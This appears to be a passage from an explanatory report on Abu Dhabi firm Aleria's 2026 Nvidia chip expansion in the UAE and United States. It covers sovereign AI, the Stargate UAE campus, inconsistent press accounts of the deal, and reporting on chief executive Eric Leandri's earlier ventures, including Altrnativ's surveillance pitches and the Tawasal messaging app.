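# Aleria's March 2026 agreement with Nvidia for AI infrastructure in the UAE and the United States

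## What is sovereign AI, and why is the UAE buying AI chips?

Aleria is an Abu Dhabi company that sells sovereign AI, meaning artificial intelligence whose data, computers and software a country or organisation controls itself. On 19 March 2026 it announced a large expansion using machines from the American chipmaker Nvidia. According to Aleria's *8,640 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs to power sovereign AI workloads in US* (2026), the 8,640 chips are for the United States, where the company wants to reach 16,000. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is due to receive 28 cabinets of a newer Nvidia computer, the DGX Vera Rubin NVL72, later.

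### Chips, racks and data centres

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw images, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. AI models need similar processing. A model is essentially a long list of numbers. To produce an answer, a computer converts the question into numbers and multiplies them by the model's numbers, layer after layer. A GPU does thousands of these multiplications at once, so it handles most of the calculation in modern AI. An ordinary processor, the CPU, feeds it data and instructions.

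Companies use GPUs to train AI models and to run them. Training builds a model from data. The model makes a prediction, and software measures how wrong it was and adjusts the model's numbers slightly, repeating this until the predictions are good. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. One request takes very little computing, but requests keep coming, and each contains whatever the user typed or attached. Whoever runs the inference computers therefore handles users' data, which is a large part of the argument for sovereign AI.

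One GPU is far too small for the largest models, so manufacturers wire many together. Nvidia sells its largest AI systems by the rack, a cabinet of connected computers. HPE (2026), a computer maker that sells its own version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, lists 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in each rack, with fast links between the chips and liquid cooling. The market researcher TrendForce estimated that a 72-chip rack of the preceding generation draws about 140 kilowatts, according to a newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2025) equates a gigawatt, which is a million kilowatts, with the electricity use of about 700,000 homes, so such a rack draws as much as roughly 100 homes.

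An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings that supplies such racks with power, cooling and network connections. The industry usually measures its size in megawatts (thousands of kilowatts) because the power supply limits how many racks an operator can run. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits.

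Nvidia is the usual supplier, partly because it sells complete working systems that buyers might otherwise have to assemble themselves. Its Vera Rubin rack combines seven kinds of chip, and by July 2026 it was already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*). Governments and national projects buy from the same product range. That month Nvidia (2026) announced a Japanese national AI project with 27,500 of its Rubin GPUs, more than 13 times the number in Aleria's 28 racks.

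There are alternatives to Nvidia. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) described plans by Humain, a Saudi AI company, to split a gigawatt of capacity evenly between Nvidia and its American rival AMD. Chinese chips are politically harder for the UAE to choose. The country agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Patel and colleagues also judged in 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese maker, lacked the capacity to sell its AI chips abroad.

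### Sovereign AI in everyday terms

Suppose a hospital in Abu Dhabi wants an AI model to summarise patient records but is not allowed to send them to a foreign cloud. With an ordinary commercial service, the hospital would send each record to the provider's data centre, perhaps on another continent. While the model processed it, the record would be on machines run by a foreign company, under foreign law. The hospital would also depend on that company to keep the service running.

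With sovereign AI, a hospital or a local operator it trusts installs computers inside the country and runs the AI model on them, so patient records never cross the border. Rules that keep data in the country therefore create demand for chips, because someone local has to buy and run the hardware. Nvidia promotes Vera Rubin to health care and financial organisations that must meet regional requirements when they run AI.

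Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that 70 per cent of digital activity, such as online shopping and food delivery, does not need sovereignty. The remaining 30 per cent includes health care, finance, government operations and personal data. These percentages look like a rule of thumb, and Leandri has a financial interest in selling computers, but the distinction is sensible. He also worries that a company that gives its designs or investment plans to a large technology firm may end up competing with that firm.

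Leandri also argued that keeping data and chips in the country is not enough without control of the software. Others use the term "sovereign AI" more loosely. Oracle (2025), an American company, described Nvidia chips in its own Abu Dhabi cloud region as support for sovereign AI, so a customer can learn little from the label alone about who controls the system.

### Why the UAE wants computing power

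The UAE appointed a minister for artificial intelligence in 2017, before the current AI boom, and its leaders see the industry as one way to shift the economy away from oil. Demand for chips now comes from two fairly distinct sources.

One is the state itself. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that a framework announced in April 2026 aims to bring agentic AI into half of government sectors, services and operations within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks with little supervision. The emirate of Abu Dhabi also aims to run what it calls an AI-native government by 2027. Much of that work would involve records like those in the hospital example.

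The other reason is to export AI services. Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, has said the UAE could sell them to the world, much as it sells energy now. He has spoken of infrastructure that could reach about four billion people, but EconoTimes found no method behind that number, and G42 named no overseas customers when it announced its main project. The export business is only an ambition so far. The government's own use of AI is a firmer reason to buy chips because it does not depend on finding foreign buyers.

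### The Abu Dhabi campus

By March 2026 the UAE already had a far larger project under construction. In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States.

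Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of computers that will form the first part of the campus, followed a week later. It is named after Stargate, the programme of American data centres that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is building with partners. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the official account of the launch on mohamedbinzayed.ae, lists the partners and their roles. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the computers, and Cisco supplies the networking and security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

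The plan for that first phase calls for roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips of the generation Aleria is placing in the United States. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 1,400 racks, which need a little under 200 megawatts at 140 kilowatts per rack.

At full capacity, the whole campus could consume power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). IT Business Net gives a higher estimate of about 52 terawatt-hours a year, or 30 per cent of what the country used in 2025. This estimate adds 18 per cent to the computers' own consumption for cooling and other overheads, and assumes that everything runs at full load all year. No data centre does that, so the estimate is an upper limit. All the UAE's data centres together used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025.

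How much of this is running? None of it, on the public evidence of late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a tracking page updated on 23 November, lists the site as under construction with zero megawatts in operation. Epoch's latest satellite image of the site was then a year old, so the zero is partly an inference. Still, the builders' own statements give no reason to doubt it:

- In October 2025 G42 said construction was progressing steadily towards delivery in 2026, and expected the full gigawatt in three years, as The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported.
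- In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi state investment fund Mubadala, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 workers were on site by then, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).
- In late October 2026, with that quarter over, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts at some point in the year and had given no date.

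Epoch projects that the first two buildings will reach 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, in December 2026. It bases this partly on a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which ran more than a year late. Its median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, somewhat earlier than G42's own three-year schedule implies.

The campus may also be split across several sites. War broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Sources told Reuters in September that the first phase would go ahead on its original site with extra protection, while the remaining capacity would probably be spread around the country, some of it underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that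 the project's details were under continuous review, which does not really contradict the sources.

### G42, and where Aleria fits

In May 2025, Patel and colleagues called G42 "by far the most dominant player" in the UAE's data centres and computing. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds and runs data centres, including Stargate UAE. Another arm, Core42, operates GPUs and sells access to them in the UAE and abroad. Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in G42, holds a seat on its board and was its biggest customer as of May 2025.

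G42 has close ties to the state. The US Commerce Department calls it the UAE's national AI champion, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. According to Patel and colleagues, the May 2025 agreement gave G42 a quota to import 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year. It would keep a fifth of them and pass the rest to American companies. G42's position also depends on the US government, which must approve such shipments.

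Aleria is newer and much smaller. It dates from January 2025 and developed within International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate. Its 28 planned racks would hold 2,016 GPUs, about 2 per cent of the number planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE, although Aleria's Vera Rubin chips are a generation newer. In November 2025, Oracle announced more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs for its Abu Dhabi cloud region. The American part of Aleria's plan is larger, with a 25-megawatt data centre, but Core42 already had a 70-megawatt campus in New York State in 2025.

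The deal adds little to the UAE's planned computing power. Aleria's case for it is about who runs the machines. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate Stargate UAE, whereas Aleria offers governments and large companies systems that they own and operate themselves. A ministry might use ChatGPT for routine letters but want its own system for medical or tax records, so the two projects can serve the same government for different work. They also share a patron, since Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs IHC.

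## What was announced, and which chips go to which country?

Under the plan Aleria published in March 2026, the Blackwell Ultra chips go to the United States and the Vera Rubin racks go to the UAE. Some later reports were unclear about this split, and one put the Blackwell Ultra chips in the UAE. The confusion is understandable, because five months earlier Aleria had announced other Blackwell Ultra machines for the UAE.

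### October 2025: machines for the UAE

On 15 October 2025 Aleria said it had "recently procured" DGX GB300 systems from Nvidia, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *Aleria leads the charge in building UAE’s sovereign AI future* (2025). DGX is Nvidia's brand for complete AI computers that it designs itself. The GB300 combines Blackwell Ultra GPUs with Nvidia's Grace CPUs. DDN, a Californian firm, supplied the storage, which has to feed data to the GPUs fast enough to avoid leaving them idle. Mbuzz provided specialists in SuperPOD, Nvidia's design for joining many DGX machines into one cluster.

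Five days later the project had become a "strategic partnership" with Nvidia to create AI and cloud infrastructure "built, managed, and operated entirely within the UAE", a phrase that appears in both Aletihad's *Aleria and NVIDIA partner to build UAE’s next-generation sovereign AI* (2025) and Zawya's *Aleria and NVIDIA unveil UAE's next-gen sovereign AI and cloud ecosystem*. Little else had changed, including the hardware and the comment from Marc Domenech, Nvidia's regional director for business customers. The partnership seems to be a grander name for a purchase Aleria had already made.

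It is harder to tell whether Aleria had the machines by then. Techitup Middle East's *Aleria, NVIDIA, and MBUZZ Drive UAE's Sovereign AI Vision* says the company "has acquired" them, which suggests a completed purchase, while the partnership text says Aleria "will deploy" them. Both can be true, since a company can buy machines well before it installs them. No version gives a quantity, so the order could have been a single rack of 72 GPUs or dozens of racks.

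The October texts also differ on the chips. Most of them mention Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, alongside the GB300, which contains no Hopper chips. This is more likely a slip than a plan to run older Hopper computers beside the new ones, because the summary at the top of Zawya's copy gives Hopper as the architecture of the GB300 installation. By 29 December, "Blackwell" had replaced "Hopper" in StorageNewsletter's *Aleria Partners with Nvidia to Accelerate the UAE’s Sovereign AI* (2025), an edited copy of the same announcement. That fits the product name, but it is unclear whether Aleria or the editor made the correction.

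### March 2026: most of the chips go to the United States

DDN and Aleria then announced a joint product, the Sovereign AI Factory, on 16 March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's conference for developers and customers in San Jose, California. It combines Nvidia computers, DDN storage and Aleria's software. DDN (2026) said the partners had already secured "hardware allocations" of both GB300 and Vera Rubin machines. An allocation is a share of production that a supplier reserves for a customer before delivery, and it may not be a binding sale. The partners planned ten sites within 24 months, including in the UAE, the United States, Oman and Brazil, but did not say how many machines each site would get.

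Three days later, in the release of 19 March, Aleria announced 8,640 Blackwell Ultra GPUs for the United States, a target of 16,000, and a 25-megawatt data centre there. For the UAE it announced 28 Vera Rubin racks, which it called one of the first deployments of such systems in the region.

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. The 8,640 GPUs would fill exactly 120 racks of 72, so that number looks like a count of particular machines. The 16,000 figure does not divide into whole racks and is probably a rounded target. Aleria wrote only that it "plans to deploy" the 28 racks in the UAE, and its chief executive, Leandri, described them as "to come".

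With 2,016 GPUs in the UAE's racks, about 81 per cent of the expansion's chips would be in the United States at first, and 89 per cent if Aleria reached 16,000 there. The UAE's share of the computing power would be higher than its share of the chips, because its chips are newer. This is a change from October, when everything was to be inside the UAE.

Aleria said it was expanding into the United States to meet demand from existing customers, without saying which of them need computers there. But the same release promises that customers' AI will run "entirely within their own jurisdiction", which an American data centre would not provide for an Emirati ministry. Aleria may have American customers, although its release names none. UAE Preferred's *Aleria Rolls Out Sovereign Nvidia AI Systems Across US and UAE*, an article on a site that promotes business between the two countries, mentions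 computing for the American government and American companies.

The US total is also inconsistent. In the headline and opening paragraph, Aleria plans to expand "to 16,000" GPUs in the United States, which means installing 8,640 and later adding at most 7,360 more. Further down, the expansion "adds 16,000", which could mean 16,000 on top of the 8,640, or 24,640 altogether. The lower total is much more plausible because it is in the headline and because even 16,000 of these chips would be difficult to power in a 25-megawatt data centre. The phrase "adds 16,000" probably counts the whole plan as though Aleria had already carried it out.

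More than one version of the release circulated. The copy in DC Post MEA's *Aleria to Deploy NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) has a different quotation from DDN's regional director, but the same numbers, the same split between countries and the same contradiction over 16,000.

### How later reports placed the chips

The National's *What the UAE's mega deal with Nvidia means for its AI sovereignty* (2026), published on 27 March, was the first long newspaper account. It kept the split between the two countries, with the Blackwell Ultra chips in the United States and the Vera Rubin systems in the UAE. But the headline presented the purchase as the UAE's, and the article opened with a UAE-based company securing thousands of chips and said the move could strengthen the country's control over its data. A reader who stopped after two paragraphs would reasonably have concluded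 that the thousands of chips were going to Abu Dhabi.

On 6 May, The National published a podcast with Leandri, Domenech and Paul Bloch, a co-founder of DDN. In the written summary, the newspaper said that Aleria had won an agreement to use advanced AI infrastructure in the UAE, "beginning with thousands of Blackwell Ultra chips". It no longer mentioned the United States or Vera Rubin.

In August, the headline of CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) presented the long-term target as a deployment already under way, although the article explained that 8,640 chips would come first, all for the United States. Two days later, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«أليريا» تضيف 16 ألف شريحة «إنفيديا» لبنيتها التحتية* (2026) ("Aleria adds 16,000 Nvidia chips to its infrastructure") reported the same total without naming a country. Neither article added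 any figures to those in the March release.

| Account | Blackwell Ultra chips | Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|
| Aleria, 19 March | 8,640 in the United States, 16,000 planned | 28 planned in the UAE |
| The National, 27 March | 8,640 in the United States, 16,000 planned | In the UAE, no number |
| The National, podcast summary, 6 May | "Thousands", in the UAE | No mention |
| CairoScene, 4 August | Up to 16,000 in the United States | 28 in the UAE |
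| Al Bayan, 6 August | About 16,000, no country | 28 in "the region" |

Aleria announced Blackwell Ultra chips for the United States. The release gives this location in the headline, the opening paragraph, the description of the American site and Leandri's quotation, so a misprint is very unlikely. Leandri also contrasts the two countries directly, with Blackwell Ultra in the United States and Vera Rubin later in the UAE.

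If the podcast summary were right that all 16,000 chips are going to the UAE, the country would receive about eight times as many chips as the 28 racks contain. All of them would also need a US export licence, which isn't required for chips that stay in the United States.

### Could the October machines explain the difference?

In October 2025, Aleria announced GB300 systems intended for the UAE, which contain Blackwell Ultra chips. Someone who treated the October and March announcements as one continuing deal could fairly describe it as starting with Blackwell Ultra in the UAE. Leandri encouraged this view in March, when he told The National that Aleria had been working with Nvidia for about five months, which goes back to the October partnership.

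There is also some evidence that Aleria has GB300 machines. DDN's *Sovereign & Enterprise AI Factory* (2026), a company blog post from the time of the conference, describes Aleria as deploying the GB300 NVL72, the rack version, with DDN storage, but does not give a location or quantity. A separate DDN customer page describes a GPU system that Aleria installed at First Abu Dhabi Bank, but does not give the number or type of chips.

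But the October machines do not fit the rest of the podcast summary. "Thousands" of chips would mean at least 28 racks of GB300, and Aleria, which advertised its numbers prominently in March, would have had good reason to advertise an order of that size in October. The summary also describes a deal "finalised in March", and the Blackwell Ultra chips in the March announcement are the ones going to the United States.

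A simpler explanation is that whoever wrote the podcast summary compressed the March announcement too far. Under that plan, the UAE is due to receive 2,016 GPUs in Vera Rubin racks, just enough to count as "thousands" of chips. Combining the UAE's half of the deal with the name of the chips going to the United States gives something very close to the summary.

Aleria may also have changed its plan between March and May, or Emirati customers may use the American chips over a network. Neither company announced a change, and CairoScene still reported in August that the chips were for the United States, though it evidently relied on the March text. Remote use would give up the local control that Aleria is selling. Unless new evidence appears, the UAE's part of the deal is the 28 Vera Rubin racks, with an unknown number of GB300 machines from the earlier purchase.

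The same caution applies to "early delivery", which The National used in March to describe the Vera Rubin systems. Aleria's release gives no delivery date. Its claim to be among the first in the region refers only to its order relative to other buyers, so the machines could still arrive late.

### What the companies did not disclose

The announcements leave out most of what a lender, a regulator or a competitor would want to know:

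- The price. Neither Aleria nor Nvidia gave a total or a price per rack, for either country.
- The contract terms. It is unclear how many of the chips Aleria has to buy and how many it merely has an option on, or whether it can cancel if the US government refuses an export licence.
- The buyer of record, meaning the legal entity that signs the purchase and takes title to the machines. The press contact on the March release belongs to Aleria Technology L.L.C., but a press contact is weak evidence of who is buying.
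- The financing. Aleria did not say whether the money comes from its own funds, its parent group, a loan or customers who pay in advance.
- The American site. The release names no state, city or landlord. Aleria could be building the 25-megawatt data centre, buying it or renting space in it.
- Delivery dates, for the chips in either country. Aleria also gave no date for reaching 16,000.

DDN's publications offer some evidence on two of these gaps, including who buys the chips. DDN sells the Sovereign AI Factory directly, under a single subscription, and told prospective customers that it manages the relationship with Nvidia and handles "everything from GPU procurement to sovereign deployment". In some projects, therefore, DDN may order the chips from Nvidia while Aleria supplies the software. But this product is for other customers, and Aleria may have bought its own machines another way.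 Mbuzz also took part in the October project, so another intermediary may be involved.

DDN said the partners had "finalized" three of the ten planned sites for operation in 2026. The 24-month schedule for all ten runs to about March 2028. If the American data centre and the 28 racks in the UAE are part of this programme, that date is a rough outer limit for when they would start operating. DDN did not identify the three sites, so their connection to the programme is a guess.

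There is no public contract, company filing or record of the American site. Nvidia does not appear to have published its own announcement. The March release quotes Domenech, by then an Nvidia vice-president, who praised Aleria's "NVIDIA-powered sovereign AI factories" but mentioned no quantity, price or date.

### What "finalised" can mean

The word comes from The National's podcast summary. Aleria did not use it in March, and its release does not mention a contract, an order or a purchase. The company announced an "expansion", which can describe anything from a signed order to an intention.

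Large hardware purchases usually go through several steps. A supplier may first reserve an allocation, and the two sides may then sign a framework agreement that sets general terms and leaves the quantities for later. A purchase order commits the buyer to a particular number of machines, often with a deposit, and delivery and payment follow. An executive could call a deal "finalised" at any step from the framework agreement onwards. Even a binding order can depend on conditions that neither party controls, such as an export licence.

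The public evidence suggests that Aleria had a serious prospect of getting the machines, but it doesn't establish a completed sale. Nvidia let the release name one of its executives, who later appeared on the podcast as one of the people behind the deal. Nvidia would be unlikely to do that for a customer with no serious prospect of delivery. DDN's statement about allocations also suggests that someone had reserved hardware before Aleria published its numbers. However, DDN is a supplier with its own interest in the deal, and it seems to have helped with the publicity, since the press telephone number on Aleria's release is also the number for DDN's marketing office.

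Aleria and Nvidia very probably had some agreement in March 2026, and the 8,640 chips for the United States are the part most likely to have been a firm order. The expansion to 16,000 was still a plan. The evidence shows that the 28 racks in the UAE were planned and probably reserved, but not that they were firmly ordered.

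## Who owns and runs Aleria?

Aleria was only 14 months old in March 2026, when it announced plans for the equivalent of 148 racks of Nvidia's largest computers. Racks of this kind cost millions of dollars each, so the total would be hundreds of millions. Very few companies of that age could raise so much alone, so Aleria's owners are the best reason to take the plan seriously. Little about them is public. Much more is known about the chief executive, Eric Leandri, and some of it is awkward for a company that wants to run AI on health and government records.

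### The link to IHC

International Holding Company (IHC), the conglomerate in which Aleria developed, started in 1998 as a fish-farming business. It is now one of the most valuable companies on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, with interests ranging from property to health care. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Royal Group, a private company he also chairs, has long held most of IHC's shares.

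Descriptions of Aleria's place in this group vary in meaning. Saying that Aleria was "developed inside" IHC explains where it came from but not who owns it today. A conglomerate can build a company with its own staff and money and then keep all the shares, sell some to outside investors, or give the managers a large stake.

Calling Aleria an "affiliate" of IHC describes their current relationship. In company law, the word usually means that one company controls another or that the same person controls both. Aleria could therefore be an affiliate of IHC even if IHC owned none of it and Sheikh Tahnoon held the shares through another company. Businesses also use the word loosely for any firm in which a group has a stake.

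Intelligence Online's *Appropriation de projet concurrent* (2026), an article in a French publication that covers the intelligence world, calls Aleria a start-up supported by the Emirates, and the English edition's headline uses "state-backed". That term is even vaguer, because it could mean that the government owns shares, lends money, buys the product or merely approves of the company. There is no public sign that the government owns part of Aleria directly, and IHC is a listed company, not a government department.

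In practice, the distinction may not protect customers much. Sheikh Tahnoon holds one of the most powerful security posts in the country and chairs the group from which Aleria came. A company with those ties would find it hard to refuse a serious request from the Emirati state, whoever owns its shares. That may reassure an Emirati ministry, but customers in Brazil or the United States, where Aleria and its storage supplier DDN also plan sites, have more reason to ask about it.

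IHC, or Sheikh Tahnoon through another company, most likely controls Aleria. This is an inference, because neither Aleria nor IHC appears to have published a list of Aleria's shareholders, the size of IHC's stake or the amount anyone has invested. It is also unclear whether Leandri owns shares. IHC's accounts may not clarify the ownership, because a start-up can be too small for a group of that size to report separately.

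The March 2026 release names one legal entity for the company, Aleria Technology L.L.C. An L.L.C. is a limited liability company, so its owners normally risk only the money they have put in. IHC's wealth makes it more likely that Aleria can pay for its machines, but if Aleria failed to deliver a system or lost a customer's data, the customer could normally claim only against the L.L.C., unless IHC had signed a guarantee.

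Sheikh Tahnoon's role also weakens the case for Aleria as an alternative to G42, which he controls. A ministry that bought from both companies to avoid relying on a single supplier would still depend on his business interests.

### Leandri's first company, Qwant

Leandri made his name with Qwant, a French search engine he co-founded to rival Google. Qwant promised not to track its users, giving up the kind of data that makes Google's advertising valuable. Leandri became a prominent critic of Google and a favourite of French politicians who wanted Europe to rely less on American technology.

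The French public bank Caisse des Dépôts was Qwant's main investor, according to French Tech Journal's *Why France Can't Quit Qwant*. Qwant struggled financially and never fully replaced its American suppliers, taking many of its search results from Microsoft's Bing. Leandri stepped down as chief executive in 2020. He still owned about 20 per cent of the company when the French cloud entrepreneur Octave Klaba tried to buy it, and French Tech Journal counted him among the obstacles to the deal.

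Qwant is a useful precedent for Aleria. At both companies, Leandri offered independence from large American technology companies, found backers close to a government, and built on an American company's product. Using American technology doesn't necessarily contradict the promise of independence. A search engine can protect its users' identities while buying results from Microsoft, and a hospital can keep its records in the country on Nvidia machines. But Qwant's history is a reason to ask which parts of a "sovereign" system its seller controls.

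Customers paid his next company, Altrnativ, for information about other people, whereas Qwant had promised to learn nothing about its users. Much of Altrnativ's work was open-source intelligence, which means collecting public material such as social media posts, company records and news articles and drawing connections between them. The two businesses need many of the same technical skills, because both gather and index large amounts of online text.

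### Altrnativ's offers to African governments

Elisa Braun, in *Destination Africa*, an investigation that Politico published in December 2022, drew on a large set of Altrnativ's internal documents. They included sales pitches for eight African governments, all with Altrnativ's logo. Six of the pitches, for Benin, Cameroon, Chad, Comoros, Gabon and the Republic of the Congo, offered what Braun called cyberweapons:

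- a device the size of a backpack that could tap and track phones up to 10 kilometres away;
- a system for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale;
- malicious software that could take over a target's smartphone.

The pitches for Ivory Coast and Senegal offered other equipment, services and intelligence training.

Cameroon is the most detailed case. Altrnativ executives met Cameroonian officials in March 2021, at a location not given in the documents, and first met with the president's office on 22 March. Less than a month later, the company followed up with a 200-page pitch and a 60-page presentation. Altrnativ's own product in the package was a search engine called Targets, which, according to the pitch, could find information about people, including their location, and map their connections from public data. Other manufacturers made the phone and internet interception tools.

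The documents also contained a 16-page report, dated June 2021, on Cameroon's finance minister. Its stated aim was to uncover corruption or insider trading, but it offered no evidence of either beyond existing press articles. It also listed the social media accounts of the minister, his wife and his children. Braun could not establish who had commissioned it, if anyone had.

Leandri acknowledged taking part in pitches to African countries. He said that his company offered only a platform for analysing public data, and that partners had added it to larger packages he did not control. "These are not our offers," he told Braun. He declined to name the partners.

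Some of the evidence supports him. The longer Cameroon pitch carried the branding of Metalexport-S, a Polish arms supplier with a subsidiary in the UAE. An arms dealer's name was in the file data for both documents. He described himself as an adviser to Metalexport-S's board and ran another company in Abu Dhabi. Two makers of interception tools that appeared in the pitch, Nexa Technologies and Trovicor, said they had never done business with Altrnativ or through it. So it is quite plausible that somebody else put the Cameroon package together.

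It is much harder to accept that Altrnativ had no control over the offers. The pitches to four of the eight countries named Leandri as the legal representative, and Altrnativ's executives met Cameroonian officials themselves. At least, the company let partners use its name and its chief executive's to sell surveillance equipment to governments with records of human rights abuse.

It is not known whether any government bought the tools. In September 2021 Altrnativ forecast African contracts that included €13.8 million from Ivory Coast, €4 million from Chad and €2.9 million from Senegal. It had offered Ivory Coast radio surveillance equipment and intelligence training, and in Chad it was preparing to monitor 300 gold mines with drones and satellite images. None of the forecast sums clearly relates to phone-hacking software.

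Leandri spoke publicly about privacy throughout this period. In September 2021 he said that he had always fought for the right to a private life. In June 2021, after a visit to Ivory Coast, he told a cybersecurity conference in Paris that European know-how could bring "sovereign technological solutions" to Africa. He was using the language of sovereignty to sell technology abroad more than three years before Aleria existed. In that market, "sovereign" referred to the government buying the technology, and the people whose phones that government might tap had no say.

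Altrnativ also recruited people with political connections. A former French ambassador to NATO joined as an adviser in 2020, and in December 2021 a former deputy director of information systems at the French president's office took charge of international expansion. There is nothing improper about these hires, but they suggest that access to officials mattered to Leandri's business well before he partnered with IHC.

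### Monitoring activists and union members in France

The same documents covered Altrnativ's work for private companies. In 2021 the campaign group ATTAC accused the luxury goods company LVMH of paying large dividends while benefiting from government help during the pandemic. Altrnativ and a crisis management firm analysed the campaign's hashtags. Their report described several activists, including Manon Aubry, a French member of the European Parliament, as "under surveillance", according to Politico's *Cyber surveillance investigates critics, rivals and employees* (2022).

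The report's author judged that the campaign was not yet a significant risk to LVMH and recommended an alert system for future ones. There is no evidence that LVMH asked for the work. The head of the crisis management firm, a former LVMH employee, said she had used LVMH as a test case for Altrnativ's services and had not billed it.

Around the same time, Altrnativ helped the security company Maegis with a project about Lesieur, a French maker of cooking oil that planned to merge two factories near Bordeaux and lay off dozens of people. The aim was to detect opposition, identify activist groups and prevent possible protests. Reports with the Maegis logo described four members of the CGT trade union as under surveillance. The reports also claimed that the local mayor's social media accounts and the Facebook pages of protesters and motorcycle clubs were being watched. Maegis said that this,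 too, was a single test.

Leandri told Politico that the LVMH report was one of a series of trial runs for other security and crisis management firms. He said he did not recognise the report's language and added, "We do not put anyone under surveillance."

On the public evidence, Altrnativ and its partners read and sorted posts that anyone could see, which is much less intrusive than breaking into phones. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, told Politico that European law sometimes lets a company check who is criticising it, but that constant monitoring can be a problem. Aubry said that campaigners may hold back if they expect to be watched.

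Signed invoices show that an LVMH subsidiary paid Altrnativ close to €30,000, so not all of the work was for trial purposes. In one job, Altrnativ spent a month searching the web for mentions of a controversial guest at a Louis Vuitton party in Madrid and found one article, one Facebook post and one tweet.

This French work is in some ways closer to Aleria's business than the African pitches are. It used information about ordinary people, and the customer was an organisation that wanted to know more about them. Aleria would help banks, ministries and hospitals analyse far more sensitive records, which the people concerned never chose to publish.

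### The collapse of Tawasal

Leandri's earlier work in the UAE is now the subject of a separate dispute. For a long time he ran Tawasal, a messaging app intended as an Emirati equivalent of WhatsApp or Signal. The UAE has long restricted internet calls on foreign apps, which leaves room for local ones. According to Intelligence Online's *La chute de Tawasal* (2026), a series on the app's collapse, its owners were people close to Abu Dhabi's ruling family, along with prominent financiers including Olivier Couriol, who is French, and Beny Steinmetz, who is French and Israeli.

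The series began on 9 November 2026 with Intelligence Online's *L'aventure émiratie de l'ex-PDG de Qwant* (2026), which describes how the venture turned into a conflict. According to the English edition's headline, Abu Dhabi police raided the collapsed app's offices. A raid alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, and it is unclear from the headline whom the police were investigating.

Intelligence Online's *Derrière l'effondrement du "WhatsApp émirati", l'intrigante lune de miel* (2026), published the next day, gives two causes for the crisis. One was a commercial conflict over decisions by Leandri and his successor, Timothy Klim, Tawasal's former technical director. This conflict led to the app's closure. The other was a series of attempts to turn Tawasal into a mass surveillance tool. The English headline attributes "vast surveillance requests" to Abu Dhabi's security apparatus.

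The allegation is serious, but Intelligence Online's public summary does not accuse Leandri of making the attempts. It also does not establish whether they happened under him or Klim, who at Tawasal agreed or objected, or whether anyone read users' messages. If the requests caused a crisis, somebody at the company may well have resisted them.

The New York Times made a similar claim about another popular messaging app, ToTok, in December 2019, reporting that the Emirati government was using it to follow users' conversations and movements. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores, and the UAE denied the report (Paganini, 2019, *UAE government denies using ToTok for mass surveillance*). ToTok had no known link to Leandri. Its history makes the claim about Tawasal more believable but can't confirm it.

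The allegation matters for Aleria even if Leandri did nothing wrong. If Abu Dhabi's security services did ask a local messaging company for mass access, they might also ask a local AI company, whose systems could hold bank and health records. The issue is more sensitive because Sheikh Tahnoon's government post covers national security, although the summaries of the series do not name him.

A third article, on 19 November, dealt with Aleria directly. Citing internal documents, Intelligence Online reported that Aleria had appropriated the concept of an app that Tawasal had created. The allegation resembles Leandri's warning about technology firms that end up competing with their customers, except that he would have learned Tawasal's plans by running Tawasal.

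How serious this is depends on what Aleria took. Copyright generally protects an app's code and design but not the idea behind it, and executives often carry ideas from one employer to the next. Copying code or using confidential plans would be much worse, as would Leandri developing the idea for Aleria while still in charge at Tawasal. The date Leandri left is not public. Whoever supplied the documents may have had a side in the conflict between Tawasal's owners and managers.

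The allegation concerns an app and appears unrelated to the Nvidia machines. No court ruling on it is public, and no other news organisation appears to have confirmed it. The articles' public summaries contain no reply from Leandri, Aleria or IHC, though the full versions, which are for subscribers, may include one. None of the three seems to have responded elsewhere.

### Altrnativ's liquidation

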